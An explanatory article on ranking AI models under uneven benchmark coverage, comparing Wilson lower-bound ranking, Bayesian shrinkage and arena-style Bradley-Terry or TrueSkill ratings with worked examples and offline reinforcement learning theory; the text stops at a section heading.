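# Ranking AI systems by pessimistic bounds when evaluation coverage is uneven

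## How uneven test coverage distorts a comparison

Developers, buyers and regulators compare AI models largely by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, such as exam questions, programming tasks, or scenarios that probe whether a model will help with something dangerous. The usual score is the share of items the model passes, and a leaderboard ranks models by that score. The ranking is easy to interpret when every model has been tested on the same items, but often they have not. One model may have been tested on thousands of items and another on a few dozen, and the two sets may barely overlap. A model's coverage is the set of items it has been tested on.

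Pessimistic ranking is one proposal for ordering models whose test coverage differs. It computes a range of plausible values for each model's true performance and ranks models by the low end of that range, so a model that has had little testing gets limited credit for a high score until it is tested more. Other rules rank by the best available estimate or don't produce a single order.

### Where the gaps come from

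Most pairings of a model with a benchmark have no published score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible pairings. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with scores for only 2,604 of the 11,172 pairings (23.3%). The larger shared repository that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever* is even sparser. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which would cover about 0.4% of the possible pairings even if no two results were for the same one. Five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that evaluators tested most often.

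Coverage is uneven partly because new models start with no results and benchmarks come in and out of use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) has a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with scores in 246 of 546 cells. Models from before 2023 have no score on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) or SWE-bench (software repairs), because neither test existed yet. Models from after 2024 often have none on HellaSwag, an older common-sense test that developers no longer report routinely.

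Cost is another cause of uneven coverage, especially for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. One pass through GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At such prices, evaluators run fewer tests, and the tests tend to be small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, has 89 tasks, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

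Access also matters in safety testing. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), outside researchers can attack them directly, which they cannot do if they can reach the model only through a company's interface. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that a longer list of known failures may mean only that a model was easier to test.

Developers also leave whole categories of evaluation out of their reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) checked 186 reports against seven categories of social impact. Each category was missing from at least half of the reports, and the least covered was missing from 92%. An empty cell may mean that nobody ran the test or that somebody ran it and didn't publish the result, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

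### 460 of 500 against 29 of 30

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A passes 460 of 500 items and Model B passes 29 of 30. Their point estimates, meaning their observed scores, are 92.0% and 96.7%, so a plain leaderboard puts B ahead by 4.7 points. If B had failed two more items, it would have scored 90.0% and ranked behind A.

The standard error puts a number on that fragility. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar items that nobody will ever see in full. A model's true performance is its average over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between that average and the score on one draw. For a pass rate p on n items it is

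√(p(1 − p)/n)

which comes to about 1.2 points for A and 3.3 points for B. Since n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

Treating the test items as a sample from an imagined wider pool is a choice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar items. Someone who cares only about those 30 items faces much less uncertainty. But people who consult a ranking mostly want to know how a model will do on new work, so the wider pool is the relevant one here.

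The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This gives 89.6% to 94.4% for A and 90.2% to 103.1% for B. B's upper limit is impossible, because no model can pass more than 100% of its items.

This is a known fault of the formula, which assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. With few items and a score near 100% they don't. On 30 items the textbook interval overshoots 100% for any model that passes between 27 and 29, and for a model that passes all 30 it shrinks to zero width, as if there were no doubt left. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated data where they knew the true pass rates. Even at 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

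(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It pulls the middle of the range towards 50%, strongly when n is small and barely when n is large, and the range always stays between 0 and 100%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items passed | 460 of 500 | 29 of 30 |
| Point estimate | 92.0% | 96.7% |
| Standard error | 1.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Textbook 95% interval | 89.6% to 94.4% | 90.2% to 103.1% |
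| Wilson 95% interval | 89.3% to 94.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |

The choice of interval formula can change a pessimistic ranking, so anyone who ranks by lower bounds has to say which formula they used. B's lower bound is 90.2% by the textbook formula and A's is 89.6%, so B stays in first place, but A leads by six points when the bounds are calculated with Wilson's formula.

The "95%" describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If evaluators repeatedly drew a fresh set of 30 items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain B's true pass rate. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that B's true rate lies between 83.3% and 99.4%. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, any particular interval either contains the true value or does not, and the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. A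 Bayesian credible interval does allow the more natural reading, but it needs a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each pass rate is before any testing. If every pass rate is assumed equally likely, B's credible interval runs from 83.3% to 99.2%, so the practical difference here is tiny.

Uneven coverage also makes comparisons less precise. When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item, and much of the random variation from item selection cancels because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Under Miller's formula for paired scores, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. A and B have no items in common. The standard error of the gap between them is about 3.5 points, so chance could easily produce B's 4.7-point lead. *Benchmark Prediction with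 Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) puts the share of items that two models have in common at close to 100% on carefully curated leaderboards and close to zero in deployed evaluation.

Repeat attempts don't make up for missing items either. Agents on Terminal-Bench try each of the 89 tasks five times, for a total of 445 attempts. Repetition averages out a model's inconsistency on a given task, but not the luck of which tasks are in the set. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then by Miller's formula those 445 attempts are about as informative as single attempts at 190 different tasks.

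### Few items, easy items and missing items

Both formulas account only for the chance error that comes from having few items. Uneven coverage introduces two other problems.

Uneven coverage can distort a comparison when items differ in difficulty. Suppose half of A's 500 items were easy and half hard, and A passed 245 of the 250 easy ones (98%) and 215 of the 250 hard ones (86%), for an overall score of 92%. Suppose B's 30 items were all easy, and it scored between 92% and 98%. B then has the higher overall score, even though A did better on easy items, the only kind both systems faced. Testing B on 3,000 easy items instead of 30 would cut its standard error to a tenth, but the comparison would be just as misleading.

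Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this with eight imaginary security products and six kinds of attack. Each product faced 500 trials of every attack it was tested on, so chance error was small. But a third of the product-attack pairs were untested, and some products faced mostly easy attacks. Ranking by average score then had a correlation of 0.809 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was the same to three decimal places across 20 repetitions with fresh random data, as expected from a systematic distortion. Kang arranged the gaps by hand to produce the effect, so the simulation shows that it can happen but gives little indication of how large it is on real leaderboards.

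The other problem is that some gaps are deliberate. Suppose that B's developer ran 100 items and published the 30 that made B look best. Statisticians call this non-random missingness, meaning that whether a result is missing depends on what it was or would have been. Publishing more results selected the same way would narrow the interval around an inflated score, because the failures would still be left out. A company can create the same sort of gap without meaning to mislead, for example by skipping multilingual tests because its model is weak outside English. Correcting for item difficulty may not help either, since B may fail items that most models get right.

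### Scores from pairwise votes

Much of the evidence about leaderboards comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website that compares models by visitors' votes and has no pass rates. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The platform picks each pair and changes how often each model appears as models are added and retired, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

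The obvious score would be the share of votes a model wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit led by the AI developer Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, explain why that would not do: it ignores how strong the opponents were. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. This gives each model a single number for its strength, and the gap between two models' numbers determines how often one should beat the other:

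chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400))

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that the version Arena's founders described counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The joint fit is necessary because many pairs of models have never been compared directly. In the paper's data from September 2024, only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models had been. The joint fit compares the rest through the opponents they have in common.

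A Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores, whereas a score of 92% on a known set of items is meaningful even if no other model exists. Both models in a vote answer the same prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't put either at a disadvantage. The strength of a model's opponents does vary, and the Bradley-Terry model adjusts for this much as item response theory, a family of statistical models, adjusts for the difficulty of test items.

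Chance error shrinks as a model collects more votes. In one table from Arena, a Google model with 605 votes has a margin of 25 points either side of its score, while another with 2,927 votes, nearly five times as many, has a margin of 12. In a larger Arena table, a Google model is first at 1526 ± 10, on 4,273 votes, and an Anthropic model is sixth at 1503 ± 3, on 84,375 votes. The leader has about a twentieth as many votes, as expected for a recent arrival, and its 23-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between the two.

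### The competing rules

Pessimistic ranking goes by the lower bound. On the Wilson intervals it puts Model A first, with 89.3% against 83.3%.

Ranking by best estimate orders models by the single most likely value for each. If that value is the observed score, Model B comes first, with 96.7% against 92.0%. But 30 items are weak evidence of exceptional performance, so a more careful version uses a shrinkage estimate. This moves every score towards the average of all models, with a stronger adjustment for scores based on fewer items. Whether B keeps its lead then depends on that average and the strength of the adjustment.

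The remaining option is to give each model a range of ranks. Under Arena's rule, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above its lower bound. Models A and B would each get "1 to 2". In Arena's larger table, the leader has a range of 1 to 3 and the sixth-placed model has a range of 3 to 11. Arena prints these ranges but still sorts the table by point estimate. Sorting by lower bound would swap the top two models, because the leader's score of 1526 ± 10 has a lower bound of 1516, while the runner-up's 1522 ± 5 has one of 1517.

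## The case for ranking by lower bounds

Websites that rank products or comments by user ratings have the same problem as AI leaderboards, because new entries have far fewer ratings than old ones. In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller (2009) advised web programmers to sort by the lower bound of the Wilson interval.

Miller rejected two simpler scores. Subtracting negative ratings from positive ones ranks an entry with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings above one with 600 and 400, although the first is only 55% positive and the second is 60%. Sorting by the average ranks an entry with two positive ratings and no negative ones above one with 100 positive and one negative, because 100% is higher than 99%. The Wilson lower bound avoids both mistakes. It is the lower end of the Wilson interval, and a larger z lowers it further. At z = 1.96, the entry with two ratings gets 34.2%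 and the one with 101 gets 94.6%. The bound doesn't always favour the entry with more ratings. In the first pair, the entry with 1,000 ratings gets 56.9% and the one with 10,000 gets 54.0%, so the entry with the higher share of positive ratings ranks first. Miller first used the method on a website of Chuck Norris-style jokes, and he reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg later adopted it.

### How cautious the bound should be

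The lower bounds that put Model A (89.3%) ahead of Model B (83.3%) use z = 1.96. This setting is stricter than the usual "95%" suggests, because only errors on one side matter for a lower bound. In principle, the bound exceeds the true pass rate only 2.5% of the time.

A less cautious bound reverses the order. At z = 1 (a 68% interval), B leads by 91.6% to 90.7%. The two models swap places at a z of about 1.15 (a 75% interval). Evaluators therefore have to choose z, ideally by weighing the consequences of the possible mistakes.

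B could not have taken first place at z = 1.96 even with a perfect score. When a model passes all n of its items, the lower bound reduces to

n / (n + z²)

The lower bound for 30 passes out of 30 is 88.6%. A perfect score on 32 items gives 89.28%, just below A's 89.29%, so a new system with no failures needs 33 items to overtake A. B has one failure, so it needs more than 33 items, but not hundreds. If it kept passing items at the same rate, its lower bound would be 88.6% after 58 passes out of 60 and 90.7% after 87 out of 90. A supporter of pessimistic ranking can fairly call the penalty temporary, provided someone is willing to run the extra items.

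### Conservative ratings in games and on AI leaderboards

Microsoft applied the same idea to players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill* (2006), describe a rating system that keeps two numbers for each player: a mean μ, which is the estimate of the player's skill, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty about it. The rating on display was

μ − 3σ

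A newcomer started with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, which gave a displayed rating of zero. A player with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5 would have a displayed rating of 15, lower than the 24 of a player with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1.

The designers wanted the top of each leaderboard to contain only players who were highly skilled "with high certainty" and had worked their way up from zero. Herbrich and colleagues call the displayed figure the 1% quantile, meaning a 1% chance that the player's true skill is lower, but on a normal curve the chance is closer to 0.1%, which is a severe margin. A Wilson bound with the same margin (z = 3) would give 87.6% for Model A and 72.1% for Model B.

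Xbox Live used this conservative figure only for display. To pair opponents, it calculated the chance of a draw from both players' means and standard deviations. A ranking system can therefore publish pessimistic rankings and still use its best estimates for other decisions.

Many players saw their ratings as a reward or punishment, and some protected or raised them by giving up the game, choosing their opponents carefully, or cheating. Herbrich and colleagues did not compare this with how players behaved when they could see their means, so this is evidence about public ratings in general more than about lower bounds.

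At least one current AI leaderboard uses the TrueSkill formula unchanged. According to LLM Stats' *How we measure AI* (current version April 2026), the site shows a user answers from four randomly chosen, unnamed models, and the user picks one. After every such match, the site updates each model's mean and standard deviation and publishes μ − 3σ, but never the mean. LLM Stats says this keeps a model's rating low after a single "hot streak", because its standard deviation is still large. The site uses this rule for the leaderboards built from users' votes and for the index on its front page, but not for the composite LLM Stats Score, which is a weighted mean of benchmark results with no deduction for uncertainty (LLM Stats, 2026).

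DuelLab, a second site, applies the rule only within individual games. Its *About this benchmark* page describes a contest in which models write programs to play unpublished strategy games. A model's score in each game is its rating minus its uncertainty. Its overall score is a plain average over the games in which it has played at least one match, so there is no penalty for missed games. DuelLab warns that its leaderboards are not yet final.

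A site can use TrueSkill without ranking by lower bounds. TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* presents a modified version of the system, calls the rating a best estimate of skill, and doesn't mention subtracting anything from it.

### Choosing from data that somebody else collected

The theoretical argument for lower bounds comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to make good decisions from a fixed set of past records when gathering more is impossible. A buyer who has to pick a model from published scores is in much the same position. In the simplest version of the problem, the multi-armed bandit, each of several options gives a random reward, and the aim is to pick the one with the highest average reward. Here the options are models, and each result on a test item is an observation, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

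*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which picking the highest observed average goes wrong. The best option always pays exactly 1/2. Every other option pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 1/4. Most of the data come from the best option, and the others have only a few observations, perhaps one each. An inferior option with a single observation has a one-in-four chance of showing a perfect average, which beats 1/2. With ten such options, there is a 94% chance that at least one does. More data on the best option don't help, because its average was already accurate.

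The same thing can happen on a leaderboard. Suppose an established model has passed 460 of 500 items, and 20 newcomers with true pass rates of 85% have been tested on 30 items each. A newcomer scores above the established model's 92% if it passes at least 28. Any one newcomer has a 15% chance of this, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 96%. A ranking by observed score would therefore almost always put one of the weaker models first. A ranking by Wilson lower bounds at z = 1.96 never would, because even a newcomer that passed all 30 items would have a lower bound below the established model's.

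Each newcomer's score is right on average, but choosing the highest score introduces a bias. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, attribute this to a spurious correlation between the choice and the errors. The same data determine both, so the chosen option tends to be one whose score is too high. Options with the fewest observations have the largest errors, so an option can rank first mainly because there is little data on it.

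Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a general version of the example. For any sample size of 500 or more, there is a problem in which the best option supplies over 90% of the data, yet picking the option with the highest observed average still has an expected loss of nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't establish how common such problems are, but it shows that a large dataset, even one mostly about the best option, isn't enough to make choosing by observed averages safe.

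### What the lower-bound rule guarantees

Choosing the option with the highest lower bound comes with a guarantee whose proof takes only a few lines. Let μᵢ be the true pass rate of model i, and let its interval run from Lᵢ to Uᵢ. Assume for now that every model's interval contains its true rate. Let i be the best model and j the model with the highest lower bound. Then

μⱼ ≥ Lⱼ ≥ Lᵢ

The first step holds because model j's true rate lies inside its interval, and the second because no model has a higher lower bound than j. Subtracting both ends from μᵢ gives

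μᵢ − μⱼ ≤ μᵢ − Lᵢ ≤ Uᵢ − Lᵢ

The left-hand side is what the buyer loses by choosing j instead of the best model, and it is at most the width of the best model's interval. Jin and colleagues prove a version of this for decisions made over many steps, where the loss is at most twice the uncertainty penalty along the best course of action.

The other models' intervals don't appear in the result. Adding a hundred barely tested models with very wide intervals would not change the limit on the loss, as long as all the intervals still held. A guarantee for ranking by observed scores has to allow for both the best model scoring too low and the chosen model scoring too high. Any model could be the chosen one, so the guarantee has to cover the largest error on the leaderboard, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

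The proof holds for any model i, not only the best one, so the chosen model can't trail any model by more than the width of that model's interval. This matters most to a buyer who already has a reliable option. Model A's interval is 4.8 points wide, so whichever model tops a lower-bound ranking that includes A will be at most 4.8 points worse than A. Picking the highest observed score doesn't guarantee this, since B could be almost 11 points worse than A even with both true rates inside their intervals.

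The guarantee is much weaker when the best model has had little testing. If B is the better model, the relevant interval is B's, which is 16 points wide. A could be up to 10 points worse than B, the distance from A's lower bound to B's upper bound.

Jiang and Xie also distinguish securing the highest guaranteed performance from limiting regret, the loss relative to the best available option. The lower-bound rule directly serves the first aim, on which A is clearly ahead, with a guaranteed 89.3% against B's 83.3%. A and B are nearly tied on regret, since the largest possible loss is about 10 points from choosing A and about 11 from choosing B. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with two options whose largest possible losses are equal. The lower-bound rule picks one of them, although choosing between them at random would halve the regret.

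The case for ranking by lower bounds is strongest when the good options are also well tested. Across all possible problems, including those where the best option has hardly any data, ranking by the best estimate or even by the upper bound has the same worst case as ranking by the lower bound, up to constant factors.

### Why the margin must grow with the number of models

The proof assumed that all the intervals contained their true values simultaneously. Ordinary 95% intervals don't guarantee this. Among 100 models, about five intervals are expected to miss their true values, and ranking by lower bounds tends to move models whose lower bounds are too high to the top. Comparing more models therefore requires wider intervals.

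Rashidinejad and colleagues set the width with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the observed average is more than t away from the true one is at most

2 exp(−2nt²)

Suppose there are K models and the acceptable chance of any miss at all is δ. Allowing each model a chance of δ/K keeps the total within δ. Setting the expression above equal to δ/K and solving for t gives the amount to subtract from each score:

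t = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

The margin grows slowly with the number of models, which appears only inside a logarithm. With δ at 5%, going from two models to 100 widens the margin by 38%, while going from 30 items to 500 shrinks it by 76%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of scores, but its margin is wide. With just two models, it subtracts 6.6 points from A and 27 from B, giving lower bounds of 85.4% and 69.6%. The same correction works with the Wilson interval, which is narrower but only approximate. The evaluator divides the 5% by the number of models and looks up the matching z.

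| Models compared | z | Lower bound for A (460 of 500) | Lower bound for B (29 of 30) | Items a perfect newcomer needs to pass A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 89.3% | 83.3% | 33 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 87.9% | 74.3% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 86.7% | 66.7% | 80 |

Model B, which has had little testing, loses almost 17 points between the first row and the last, while A loses less than three. Neither has answered any more items. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to accept that a new model's rank depends partly on how many other models are on the leaderboard.

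Miller's formula uses z = 1.96 regardless of how many models are ranked, and LLM Stats always subtracts three standard deviations. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, subtracting three standard deviations keeps the chance that at least one lower bound is too high below 5% for up to 37 models.

With these wider margins in place, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected loss of the lower-bound rule is at most a constant times

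√(ln(2NK) / sN)

where N is the total number of observations and s is the best option's share of them. The product sN is roughly the number of observations of the best option. In the example with the sure payment of 1/2, the loss therefore shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

### When the most-tested option is a better choice

Rashidinejad and colleagues also found that the lower-bound rule is not the best available when the best option accounts for more than half of the data. A buyer then does better to ignore the scores and pick the option with the most observations. The expected loss from doing so shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, while the guaranteed limit on expected loss under the lower-bound rule shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. If the best option accounts for two-thirds of the data, for example, 100 observations are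 enough to keep the expected loss from picking the most-sampled option below 0.3 points out of 100.

Picking the most-sampled option fails completely if the best option's share of the samples is below half, so the buyer has to know whether that share is above or below half. Changing the lower bound's margin doesn't remove this difficulty. With an extremely large margin, the rule picks the most-sampled option, and with a margin of zero it picks the option with the highest average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single margin is optimal in both situations.

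The assumption that the best option dominates the data is reasonable when the data records an expert's decisions, since an expert mostly makes the right choice. It is much less plausible for AI evaluation, where older models have had more time to collect results and a leading model can be new, as on Arena. In the running example, model A accounts for 500 of the 530 items, but that is evidence of its quality only if evaluators tested it more because it was good.

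The difficulty also disappears when the buyer can choose a model separately for each of two or more kinds of task, such as programming and translation. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that choosing by lower bounds is then optimal, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of what share of the data comes from the best options.

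## The case for ranking by best estimates

Most people consult a ranking to find out which model is probably better. A lower bound indicates how good a model is at the very least, which for a barely tested model is far below the best estimate. By the formula that Miller recommends, a model that has been tested on only one item and passed it has a lower bound of 20.7%. If the other models on the leaderboard average 85%, nobody's best guess for this one would be 20.7%.

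*How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticizes Miller's rule on these grounds. A lower bound, its author writes in the comments, makes every entry "guilty until proven innocent", because an entry without data counts as a bad one. The post instead proposes starting each entry at the average quality of all entries and adjusting from there based on its own results. The author says lower bounds appeal to people who have no estimate of the average because they don't want to take a risk on unproven entries. Once they have an estimate, they have much less reason to be so cautious.

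### Adding imaginary items to the score

The simplest best estimate, the observed score, puts Model B first. But it gives a result on 30 items the same weight as a result on 500, and the bandit example from Rashidinejad and colleagues shows how badly that can fail. The LessWrong post's case for a shrinkage estimate is much stronger than the case for the observed score.

The calculation starts from a prior, for which a beta distribution is the convenient choice. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives a pass rate p a weight proportional to

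p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

with an average of a/(a + b). If a model's true pass rate is p, the chance that it passes k of n items is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. The product is another beta distribution, called the posterior, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its average, the posterior mean, is the shrinkage estimate:

(a + passes) / (a + b + items)

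In effect, every model starts with a + b imaginary items, of which it has passed a. Suppose the prior has a mean of 85% and is worth 20 items, so a is 17 and b is 3. Model A then scores 477/520 and Model B scores 46/50. If the prior is worth 40 items, A scores 494/540 and B scores 63/70.

| | Prior worth 20 items | Prior worth 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (460 of 500) | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Model B (29 of 30) | 92.0% | 90.0% |
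| Chance that B is the better model | about 57% | about 37% |

The 20 imaginary items lower A's score by a quarter of a point and B's by almost five points. A overtakes B when the prior is worth about 22 items. This threshold depends on the prior mean: it is 13 items at a mean of 80% and 88 items at 90%. If the prior mean is 92% or more, B leads however strong the prior is.

The model with the higher estimate is usually, but not always, more likely to be better. With a prior worth 25 items, A's estimate is slightly higher, yet B is still slightly more likely to be the better model. B's true rate is probably a little above A's, but there is a small chance that it is far below, which lowers B's estimate.

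The ranking rules disagree only when some models have been tested more than others. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Don't Pass@k* that ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by average score if every model gets the same number of attempts and the prior treats all pass rates as equally likely. With equal attempts, the order is also the same under any other beta prior that all the models share, and under the Wilson lower bound.

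### Fitting the prior

The strength of the prior stands for how much models really differ. Under a beta prior with mean m, true pass rates have a standard deviation of

√(m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1))

With a mean of 85%, the standard deviation of models' true scores is 7.8 points under a prior worth 20 items and 5.6 points under one worth 40. B's 96.7% is believable if models vary a lot, but luck is the more likely explanation if nearly all of them are close to 85%.

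The LessWrong post compares an entry that has five positive votes and no negative ones with another that has 40 positive and 10 negative. Miller's formula gives them 56.6% and 67.0%, so the second always ranks higher. Under shrinkage, the order depends on the website. Where the average entry gets 90% positive votes, the first entry wins at any prior strength, because it is probably typical and the second entry's votes show that it is worse than that. Where the average is 50%, the first entry wins only if the prior is worth fewer than four votes, which would mean that quality varies very widely between entries.

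To fit the prior, the post sets the mean to the share of positive votes across the whole site. It then chooses a + b by maximum likelihood, taking the value that makes the observed results most probable. A rougher method estimates a + b from the spread of the models' scores. Suppose a group of models have each faced 100 items and average 85%. Chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If the actual standard deviation is 8.5 points, removing the part due to chance implies a prior equivalent to about 20 items. If it is 6.6 points, the prior is equivalent to about 40. But with only ten models on the leaderboard, the standard error of the spread is about 2 points, so the data would provide little evidence for one prior over the other, even though the two priors rank A and B in opposite orders.

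A prior can also do harm. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition under which shrinkage reduces the average squared error of a single estimate:

(1 − w)² × (true rate − prior mean)² < (1 − w²) × v

Here w is the weight on the model's own score and v is the variance of that score's chance error. With a prior worth 20 items, w is 0.6 for B, and the condition holds if B's true rate is between about 68% and 94%. If B's true rate is 96%, shrinkage makes its estimate worse. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* finds that shrinkage is most likely to hurt when the score is already precise or the prior mean is far from the truth.

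The prior mean can easily be far from a model's true score when the models are not comparable. A leaderboard that mixes the newest systems with small or outdated ones will pull a strong newcomer's estimate towards an average that is a poor guide to its performance. Evaluators can fit a separate prior for each group, but then the choice of group can decide the ranking. If B is grouped with a family whose earlier members averaged 93%, it leads however strong the prior is, but it may not lead if it is grouped with all the other models at 85%. Two models with identical results could also get different scores because different companies built them, which a buyer may find reasonable but a competitor will not.

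Ranking by best estimates is also awkward at the other extreme, where a model has no results at all. Such a model gets the prior mean, so it would rank at 85%, above a model that had passed 840 of 1,000 items. The post's author concedes that it is debatable whether this is better than assuming an untested model performs badly.

### What the commenters compared

Several commenters on the LessWrong post doubted that the choice would make much difference. One had ranked vendors by customer feedback using both the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, and recalled that the two never differed by more than 10%. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian credible interval with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior.

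That compares two ways of calculating an interval, while the post is about whether to rank by the low end or the average. For A and B, the lower ends of the Jeffreys intervals are 89.4% and 85.5%, so A ranks first, as it does with Wilson. The averages of the same two distributions are 91.9% and 95.2%, so B ranks first. A Bayesian can rank pessimistically too, so switching from Wilson to Bayes changes little unless the evaluator also stops using the low end.

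The author thought that the results could differ greatly from those of Miller's rule, because a and b can take any values, but couldn't say whether the differences were large on typical data. A commenter replied that the method could be "hugely inferior" if the values were badly chosen, and suggested trying it on toy data before recommending it to everyone.

### The same worst case for every rule

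The lower-bound rule comes with a guarantee that limits the loss to the width of the best model's interval. That might seem to settle the matter for anyone worried about bad outcomes. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that it doesn't. They study the same problem of choosing one option from a fixed set of past observations, and they put pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules into a single family. Each option gets the score

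observed average + α/√n

where n is its number of observations, and the buyer picks the highest. A negative α gives a lower bound, zero gives the plain observed average, and a positive α gives an upper bound. In the running example, B comes first for any α above about −0.34, and A for any α below it.

Their first theorem concerns what no rule can avoid. Whatever the method, there is some set of true averages for which the expected loss is at least a constant times

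1/√(smallest n)

Their second theorem says that every rule in the family comes close to this limit, as long as α isn't too extreme. With k options and a small error probability δ that shrinks as the data grow, α can be anything from −√(2 ln(k/δ)) to +√(2 ln(k/δ)), and the expected loss is at most

12 × √(ln(k/δ) / smallest n)

The two limits differ only by a logarithmic factor, so pessimism has no real advantage over optimism or neutrality in the worst case. Each rule fails by misjudging the least-tested option. A pessimistic rule rejects that option even when it is the best, while an optimistic rule picks it even when it is poor, and a neutral rule makes the same mistake after a lucky result.

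The theorem describes how losses shrink as data accumulate, but its bound is too loose to be useful with as little data as the running example has. With 30 items for the least-tested model, the upper limit on the loss exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

### When each rule wins

Rules with the same worst case can still perform very differently on a given problem. Xiao and colleagues derive a limit on each rule's loss, and the limit depends on which options have many observations.

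| Rule | The loss is small when |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | at least one good option has many observations |
| Observed average | a good option and all the options worse than it have many observations |
| Upper bound | all the options worse than some good one have many observations |

The plain average compares poorly with the other two rules, because they also do well wherever it does well. This counts against the raw point estimate but not against shrinkage, which is outside the family of rules that adjust scores by α/√n. That adjustment always pushes scores in one direction. Shrinkage moves a score up or down toward the prior mean, and for large n it fades faster, in proportion to 1/n.

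The lower bound needs only one good option with plenty of data, and Xiao and colleagues turn this into an argument for it. Suppose m of the k options, picked at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. Their Proposition 1 says that the lower-bound rule has a smaller limit on its loss than the upper-bound rule with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

This is 50% with two options, one of them covered, and 99.6% with ten options, five of them covered. The same argument works against the plain average. The proposition compares limits on losses, so the researchers also simulated the losses themselves. With two options, the lower and upper bounds each did best on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the lower bound's share quickly approached 100%.

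The case for ranking by best estimates depends on coverage being random. Ranking by upper bounds works best when evaluators have tested the bad options thoroughly and the good ones little. In simulations with 100 options, it beat the other two rules when the best option, or the best ten, had very few observations. That pattern would be very unlikely if coverage were random, but it could easily arise on an AI leaderboard, where the best model may also be one of the newest.

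Xiao and colleagues also prove that, even with only two options, every rule does far worse on some problem than another sensible rule would. The ratio between their losses can grow exponentially with the square root of the smaller sample size. To distinguish between the rules, they propose judging each rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's true average. By that standard, the lower bound is nearly optimal and the other two are not. But the standard allows larger losses when the best option has hardly any data, which is where pessimism does worst, so a supporter of best estimates has little reason to accept it.

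### The smallest loss on average

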